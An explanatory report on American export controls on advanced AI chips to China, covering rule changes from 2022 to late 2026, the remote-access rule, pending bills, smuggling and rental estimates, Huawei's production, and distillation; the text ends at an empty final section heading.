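American export rules restrict China's civilian companies as well as its armed forces, because the PLA can later use a model that a civilian company trains. Exporters need a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance. Officials have changed that level several times since 2022. Most revisions closed a legal way around the rules, but the one in January 2026 allowed exports of more powerful chips.

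### The control list and the licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of products that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter finds the product's code on the list, then checks whether products with that code need a licence for the destination country. Shipping without a required licence is illegal.

In its rule of 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added code 3A090 for high-performance chips and code 4A090 for computers that contain them. Officials review most applications to export these to China under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. This is close to a ban in practice, but officials can still choose to approve a sale without changing the law.

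The main reasons BIS gave were military. BIS said China was using advanced computing to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and for autonomous military systems and weapons design. It also objected to China's use of the technology to monitor its citizens. BIS was more specific about nuclear weapons than about military decision making and planning. Of the 28 Chinese organisations that the rule singled out for wider restrictions, four had worked with supercomputers that American officials believed were being used for nuclear explosive activities.

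The licence requirement covers the whole country rather than only military buyers. Several older controls applied only if an American knew that the work would contribute to a forbidden use, such as building missiles, and BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made such uses too hard to identify. A countrywide requirement applies regardless of what the seller knows about the buyer, but it also means refusing chips to hospitals and video game companies.

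### Chips made outside the United States

A law covering only exports from the United States would achieve little, because TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan. The United States therefore also uses "foreign direct product" rules, which apply American law to foreign-made items produced with certain American technology, software or equipment.

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip and pays TSMC to make it. TSMC's factories depend on American software and machines, so the chip falls under the rule. If its performance is above the limit, TSMC needs an American licence to ship it to Shanghai, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. TSMC has good reason to obey because it would struggle to run its factories without American suppliers.

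The 2022 rule created two provisions of this kind, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. It also widened an existing provision for the 28 organisations, which were already on the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations that face extra export restrictions.

### Machines that make chips

China could make the chips it can't import if it could buy the right machines, so the 2022 rule also required licences for equipment bound for factories in China that make advanced chips. Logic chips, the kind that do calculations, counted as advanced if they were from roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations, introduced in the mid-2010s, or later ones. Factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries could get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

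Skilled people were another way around the controls. An American engineer could help a Chinese factory install Dutch or Japanese machines that were outside American export law. BIS closed this route by requiring "U.S. persons", including companies as well as individuals, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, adopted their own controls in 2023. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more types of equipment and applied its controls to more foreign-made machines. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. China's chipmakers need both processors and this memory to make complete AI chips, so a shortage of either limits how many they can produce.

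### How to calculate a chip's TPP

The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP of an H200 = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

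Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes makes the score hard to manipulate. The H200 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, at roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second, but multiplying by 8 instead of 16 gives the same score. Without the multiplication, the score would double or halve depending on which speed the manufacturer quoted. The calculation also ignores sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia often includes sparsity in its advertised speeds, which makes the chips look twice as fast.

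TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips or reads its own memory, and both omissions have mattered.

### October 2023

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power (equivalent to a TPP of 4,800) and the speed of exchanging data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). That speed matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for Chinese customers that had slower connections but the same computing power. The H800 was legal to sell, and buyers could make up for much of the lost speed with careful programming.

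A year later, officials removed the limit on connections, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needed a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), BIS said the package would close loopholes and restrict China's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also introduced "performance density", a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. This deals with buyers who combine small chips. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would together match an H200, while each stayed under the limit. But if each measured 200 square millimetres, its density would be 20, far above 5.92, where the strictest controls begin for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

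Officials also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Otherwise a Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by having chips delivered to another country.

Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is only 15% of the H200's, but whose memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H200's 4,800. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, because the chip must read the model's parameters for every word or part of a word the model produces. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H200 can read them about 69 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 is at most 17% slower, despite having 85% less computing power. The H200 has a bigger advantage when a chip serves many users at once, and a much bigger one in training.

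In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and in July it said it would grant them.

### The worldwide framework of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate the supply of advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying, and all other countries had a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard quota as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 top chips. A country could double its quota by making certain commitments to the American government.

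The earlier rules depended on officials spotting suspicious buyers. A quota limits the damage even when officials miss one, because smugglers in a country that can import only 50,000 chips can't divert more than that. But a quota also limits honest buyers, and governments that considered themselves American partners objected to being in the middle group. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

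A separate rule of January 2025, which survived, deals with factories that make controlled chips without knowing who will use them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that officials now presume any advanced logic chip a factory exports is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the factory shows otherwise. A Chinese designer can therefore no longer get a chip made just by calling it harmless.

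BIS announced the end of the framework in a press release but did not repeal the regulations for another 18 months. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that in the meantime the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement counted as a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The finding had little practical effect, since the auditors can't make BIS enforce anything. But until the repeal, exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations they could ignore.

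### January 2026: H200s case by case

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell H200s to China if the government received 25% of the proceeds, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 limit of 4,800, and includes AMD's MI325X (about 20,900) but not Nvidia's newer B200 (about 36,000).

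A seller also has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Sales to China don't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than 50% of its shipments to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States.
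- The buyer screens its own customers, and the application lists any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The testing condition means a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. Anyone who applies for a licence to ship it to China directly from another country still faces a presumption of denial.

The 50% cap still allows large sales to China. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so those chips would add about 18% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated China could already use. The cap also applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales don't count toward Nvidia's limit.

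BIS changed its aims as well as its limits. In 2022 it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military purposes. In 2026 it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's and to protect the supply of chips to American customers. Both 2026 aims could be met even if China gained a great deal of computing power. The new policy resembles the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, except that its limits rise only if officials revise them.

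Case-by-case review also gives officials a lot of discretion. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, and the rule doesn't oblige it to approve any of them.

### Chinese companies abroad

A licence requirement that applies only to shipments to China does not cover chips sent to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. The 2023 rule required a licence for those shipments too, but the worldwide framework moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed.

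On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters still need a licence to supply these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A seller therefore has to find out who owns a customer as well as where it is. The guidance allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using chips they already had, but did not define "bona fide".

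This left a much simpler option. A Chinese company could rent the chips from someone else.

### November 2026: renting chips over the internet

For years American officials held that renting out computing power is not an export, because the chip stays where it is and only data cross the border. BIS gave this opinion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent thousands of H200 chips in Singapore even though it couldn't buy them.

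The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI in general.) The rule's military reasons include weapons development, as in 2022, but also cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. A large AI model can help with most of these, whereas the reasons given in 2022 applied equally to older supercomputers.

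The rule still doesn't treat renting as an export. It restricts the chips that the data centre buys. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H200s:

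12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit would be only about 333 B200 chips. The limit covers a single data centre or several that operate as one system, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings.

The rule is much better at preventing the training of AI models than at preventing their use. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about three months. The same run would take 760 chips about ten years, so nobody could train a frontier model below the threshold. But if one chip can serve ten people at once, 760 chips could serve 7,600 people. A company could also rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centres and serve 140,000 people, since each person's questions can go to a different site.

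A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold also needs a licence when it does so. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future purchases. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people.

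The new rule covers data centres abroad. It doesn't seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre inside the United States, because no chip is exported. American officials can at least inspect data centres at home more easily.

### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted. If a Malaysian bank with no connection to China wants a hundred H200s for its own use, its supplier now needs a licence. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This favours American cloud companies over local ones, but it also gives officials someone within reach of American courts to hold responsible.

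BIS threatened consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on their exports to the United States. The rule also formally repealed the worldwide framework. The United States now requires licences for a few countries instead of setting quotas for most of the world. This causes fewer disputes with partners, but smugglers can move to a country that isn't on the list.

### Export controls on AI models

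A trained model is a file, and sending controlled software or technical data abroad can count as an export, just as shipping a machine can. The framework of January 2025 created the first control on model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. It covered only the most powerful models, and only if their developers kept the weights private. Anyone can already obtain an open-weight model, so requiring a licence to export it would not keep it from a rival.

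Officials never enforced that control, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against particular AI models. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026. An executive order in June had set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to top models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

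This greatly extends export law. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet without receiving the weights, and BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export as long as they can't download it. The November rule removed the entry for model weights from the control list, so companies have no published threshold for judging which future models might need permission.

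### The law and the pending bills in December 2026

All of these rules are regulations, which the administration can change without a vote in Congress. Three bills would put tighter limits into law. Congressional leaders have agreed to add them to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, whose approval was the last needed, backed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) and Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The table compares current law with the bills as Faisal describes them. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200.

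| Activity | Law in early December 2026 | Pending bill |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Blackwell-class chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial | AI Overwatch Act: no sales for at least 18 months |
| Selling H200-class chips to China | Licence, case by case | AI Overwatch Act: Congress gets 30 days to block a licence |
| Renting large numbers of chips abroad to Chinese companies | Licence for the data centre's chips, case by case | AI Overwatch Act: limits on remote access in statute |
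| Keeping track of exported chips | Sellers check their customers | Chip Security Act: location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Selling and servicing chipmaking machines | American licences, plus allies' own controls | MATCH Act: allies get 150 days to match American controls, and servicing restricted machines needs American permission |

The ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because officials already presume that licence applications will be denied. It would mainly stop the administration from approving these sales later, as it approved sales of the H200. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

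Tracking a chip's location by timing its replies is technically feasible because no signal travels faster than light. In an optical cable, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets an authentic reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. The method can show that a chip hasn't moved to China, but not who is using it over the internet. Nvidia has said it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its own tracking software.

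When members of Congress first moved to add the measures to the defence bill in July, China called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The restrictions on servicing machines would also affect ASML, which expects to earn about 20% of its revenue in China this year.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures are much more likely to become law than they would be as separate bills. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure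 removed before the final vote.

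## Have the restrictions kept China behind?

The restrictions could succeed by leaving China with fewer chips, weaker AI models or weaker armed forces. The evidence is strong only for chips. China has far fewer than it would probably have bought without the restrictions, although smuggled and rented chips have made up part of the shortfall. The restrictions have probably slowed Chinese models too, but nobody can measure by how much, and no public evidence shows whether they have weakened China's armed forces.

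### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk reached its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and shipment data |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on known cases |
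| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data centres, scaled up for unknown ones |

More than half of this compute comes from smuggling, which American law prohibited, and renting, which it mostly did not restrict until November 2026. Less than a third comes from Chinese companies' own chips.

Most of the legally imported chips are H20s, of which China bought about 1.5 million. Each counts as only 0.15 of an H100, which understates how useful it is for running finished models.

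Legal imports could have grown quickly in 2026. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the controls. Those chips would have increased the total compute China had bought legally by more than half. But by then the Chinese government was as much of an obstacle as the American one. Nvidia reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) also describes shipments held up by regulators.

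Judging what the restrictions achieved requires guessing how many chips China would have bought without them. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other newly restricted countries had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If China had bought a fifth of them, it would have about 4 million. Instead it got about 0.9 million through legal purchases and smuggling, and rented another million. This comparison probably overstates the loss, because Chinese companies might not have matched the huge growth in American spending. But the loss would still be large if they had bought half as many.

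### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Nvidia's would match 23 million, about 26 times as much.

Epoch AI calculated Huawei's output from its supply of memory, which currently limits production more than anything else. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each supplier and how many chips that would complete:

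- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories make in quantity
- 430,000 older chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in
- 240,000 newer chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 newer chips with smuggled high-bandwidth memory

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that figure to only about 11%.

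Other estimates for 2026 are lower. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's output at less than 1% of its American competitors', but it counts only 750,000 of the newest chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute gave the Senate an estimate of 1% to 2%, comparing Huawei with all American production rather than with Nvidia alone.

Huawei's best chip does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main reason is that SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chip, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia. The restrictions on machines may therefore matter more in the long run than those on chips.

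Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384, while a comparable Nvidia rack links 72. Huawei's lower prices also narrow the gap. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's chip costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but no more memory speed per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run finished models may therefore lose less by buying Huawei's chips than a chip-for-chip comparison suggests. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027 and that Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

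### How analysts count smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up the chips that court cases and press investigations allege left the legal supply chain, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gives 700,000. Combining the two produces the middle estimate of 660,000.

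The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the biggest unknown. If they detect 80%, the true total is a quarter higher than what they have found, but if they detect 10%, it is ten times as high. A single new case can also change the estimates a great deal. Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of cases, and ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced the charges over Super Micro.

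Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This sixfold difference is hard to explain by the innocent discrepancies that are common in countries' trade figures.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep powerful chips out of China altogether. But even Epoch AI's high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled chips is less than a tenth of the world's total, and a smuggled chip is worth less than a legal one because Nvidia won't service it when something goes wrong in a large cluster.

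### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's records of equipment at Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

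The US Commerce Department opened an export-control inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments jointly confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Unnamed officials told The New York Times that Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the investigators in August 2025, saying that the head of the export control bureau had given permission. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Singapore says it asked for help with its own investigation and received little.

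Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the case became a political scandal in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang soon returned to the job, and on 1 December members of the House questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that he admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company hadn't known. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials told Nvidia.

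Two days later Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). On 8 December the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting Nvidia chips to China (Holt (2026), in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*). No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and no court or agency has publicly found that Nvidia knew of any smuggling.

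The gap in Nvidia's records matters even if the company knew nothing. Export rules rely on sellers to check their customers, and Nvidia could account for fewer than two-thirds of the processors that a major customer had imported.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting is probably China's largest single source of compute, and the estimate for it is the most uncertain. ChinaTalk started with known projects in Southeast Asia, the largest being a data centre in Malaysia that serves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It then applied a multiplier to account for unreported arrangements.

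The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It matters little how far the engineers are from the chips, because the chips that train a model exchange data mainly with each other, inside one data centre. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The two companies probably rent less inside the United States because American agencies can more easily watch what they do there.

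If that is right, some of China's best models depend little on smuggled chips or Huawei's. The November 2026 rule on remote access could then hurt Chinese developers more than earlier restrictions did. Cutting off half of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China rents would reduce the country's total by 18%. It is too early to see any effect, since data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February to get a licence.

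### How much better are the chips China can't buy?

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, with that of the best chip Nvidia could sell to China, to measure the performance gap the restrictions could create. Under the rules of early 2025, the best chip it could sell was the H20, and the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. Once the United States agreed to H200 sales, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rule. The ratio of performance per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57.

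These figures assume that the restrictions work perfectly and that no other supplier sells China a comparable chip. But smugglers have been selling the B200, which is much closer to the B300. The comparison also covers single chips rather than whole countries. A company that can buy unlimited numbers of a chip 3.54 times weaker can make up most of the difference by buying more of them, though it will spend more money and use more electricity. Limits on quality therefore have much more effect when quantity is limited too.

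Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap would last. They point to Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution but couldn't stop the technology from spreading to America and the rest of Europe. They think investment in new technology is a better way to stay ahead. But a rival that copies a technology may still be behind if the technology has kept improving. They found that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. If that continued, a rival that took five years to copy today's best chip would then face chips 11 times as fast.

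### How Chinese developers manage with less compute

One way to save compute is to use only part of a model at a time. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word, which cuts the calculation to about an eighteenth. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. As a result, it could train V3 on about 2,000 H800s in two months. Its engineers had the chips calculate while they waited for data, which made up for the H800's slow connections, a result of American rules.

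Companies can also use chips more efficiently when they run a finished model. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes two methods that Chinese companies rely on. The first is to process many users' requests in one batch, so that a chip reads the model's parameters from memory once per batch instead of once per user, though each user waits longer. The second is to have some chips process users' questions and others generate the answers, because processing a question takes a lot of calculation and generating an answer takes fast memory. Huawei makes one version of its newest chip for each job, and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the version that generates answers.

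American companies use these methods as well, so efficiency alone doesn't close the gap. Sharing may help China more, because most of its leading models are open-weight. Suppose five companies each need a model that costs $100 million to develop from scratch, or $20 million if they start from another company's published model. If the first company publishes its model, the five spend $180 million in total instead of $500 million. Foreign users who download a Chinese model run it on their own chips, so its developer can gain influence abroad without using compute at home. But the developer earns little from these users, and American companies can study the model too.

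Chinese developers still rely on American hardware. By 2025 they had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells data on supply chains. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western chips.

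### Distillation

A company that distils a stronger model sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This replaces some of the most expensive work in AI development, such as writing good examples and finding out by trial and error how a model should reason. The company can do this without having the stronger model's parameters.

Sebastian Elbaum argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) that distillation is a major reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones, and that it makes chip restrictions insufficient. He cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a useful model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train the original. But the Stanford researchers started from a finished model that Meta had already paid to train, so distillation reduced the cost of only the last stage of training.

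On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

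Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both views suit the people who hold them. If distillation is the main reason, American officials needn't conclude that the chip restrictions failed, and if it is a minor one, Chinese engineers deserve more of the credit.

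Outsiders can't distil a model they have no access to, so the models that American companies keep private offer a partial test of how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal, Chinese developers should take much longer to match private models than public ones. Claude Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations, and the blogger scaling01 expects China to need about 11 months to match it, longer than most recent lags. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did much worse at hacking than at building websites. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so there would have been fewer answers to copy. Both results are consistent with a large role for distillation, but the longer expected lag could also be because Mythos was an unusually large advance, and Moonshot may simply have put more effort into websites.

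### Would China have caught up without the restrictions?

The size of the gap between the best American and Chinese models can't show whether the restrictions have worked, even if it stays steady for years, because no one knows how large it would have been without them. If China's best model is seven months behind America's, it might have been level without the restrictions, or it might have been seven months behind anyway.

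Critics point out that the gap has narrowed since 2022. But Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and chips last for years, so Chinese companies did much of their catching up on hardware they bought legally. Supporters of the controls expect the gap to widen as Americans install newer chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the United States should therefore keep its controls. The November estimate of a lag of up to nine months would fit a widening gap, but American companies' far higher spending could explain it more simply.

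Chinese companies' own behaviour is better evidence, because it shows whether they are short of chips. In two smuggling cases where Epoch AI gives both the smuggled price and the manufacturer's price, buyers in China paid about 1.3 times the manufacturer's price in one and about twice in the other, which they wouldn't have done if they could do without the chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. The trouble DeepSeek had with Huawei's chips also suggests that the restrictions delayed it.

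A rough calculation can show how many months of delay a compute shortage causes. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei guessed, a company with half the compute reaches a given level of ability six months later, and one with 30% less reaches it three months later. If the restrictions have cut China's compute by 30% to 50%, they could explain much of a gap of four to nine months.

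The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which by the same arithmetic should put China about 17 months behind. That is roughly two to four times the actual lag. American compute is divided among several competing companies, which explains part of the difference, and distillation and shared models may explain more of it. But compute may also matter less than Amodei's figure implies, in which case the restrictions have set China back by less than three to six months.

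### Did the restrictions speed up China's chip industry?

Critics say the controls created a protected market for Huawei, and there is some evidence for this. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Nvidia losing ground to Huawei and a smaller Chinese rival. By October, Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said the company's chips outsold Nvidia's in China, although the company admits that good market-share figures are hard to get (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

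Defenders of the restrictions reply that Beijing had already chosen self-reliance. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, and CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes self-sufficiency in advanced chips as a long-standing top priority. Beijing also restricted imports of American H20 chips after Washington allowed their sale again in July 2025. The Institute for Progress adds that more American sales would barely slow Huawei, because Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips and the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many the company can make.

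Both sides can be right, because a government may want self-reliance when its companies do not. Before 2022 Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips, whatever Beijing wanted. The restrictions gave them a reason, and Huawei has gained customers, money and engineers who learn to use its products. But the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit what Huawei can make for those customers, and so far these limits seem to matter more. Huawei will nearly double the number of chips it makes this year, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that its production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.

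The balance could change in the 2030s. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's larger transistors, and Epoch AI expects the first AI chip of this kind in 2030. If Chinese companies also learn to make advanced lithography machines, the United States would lose its strongest means of control, perhaps sooner than it would have without the restrictions.

### What the PLA has obtained

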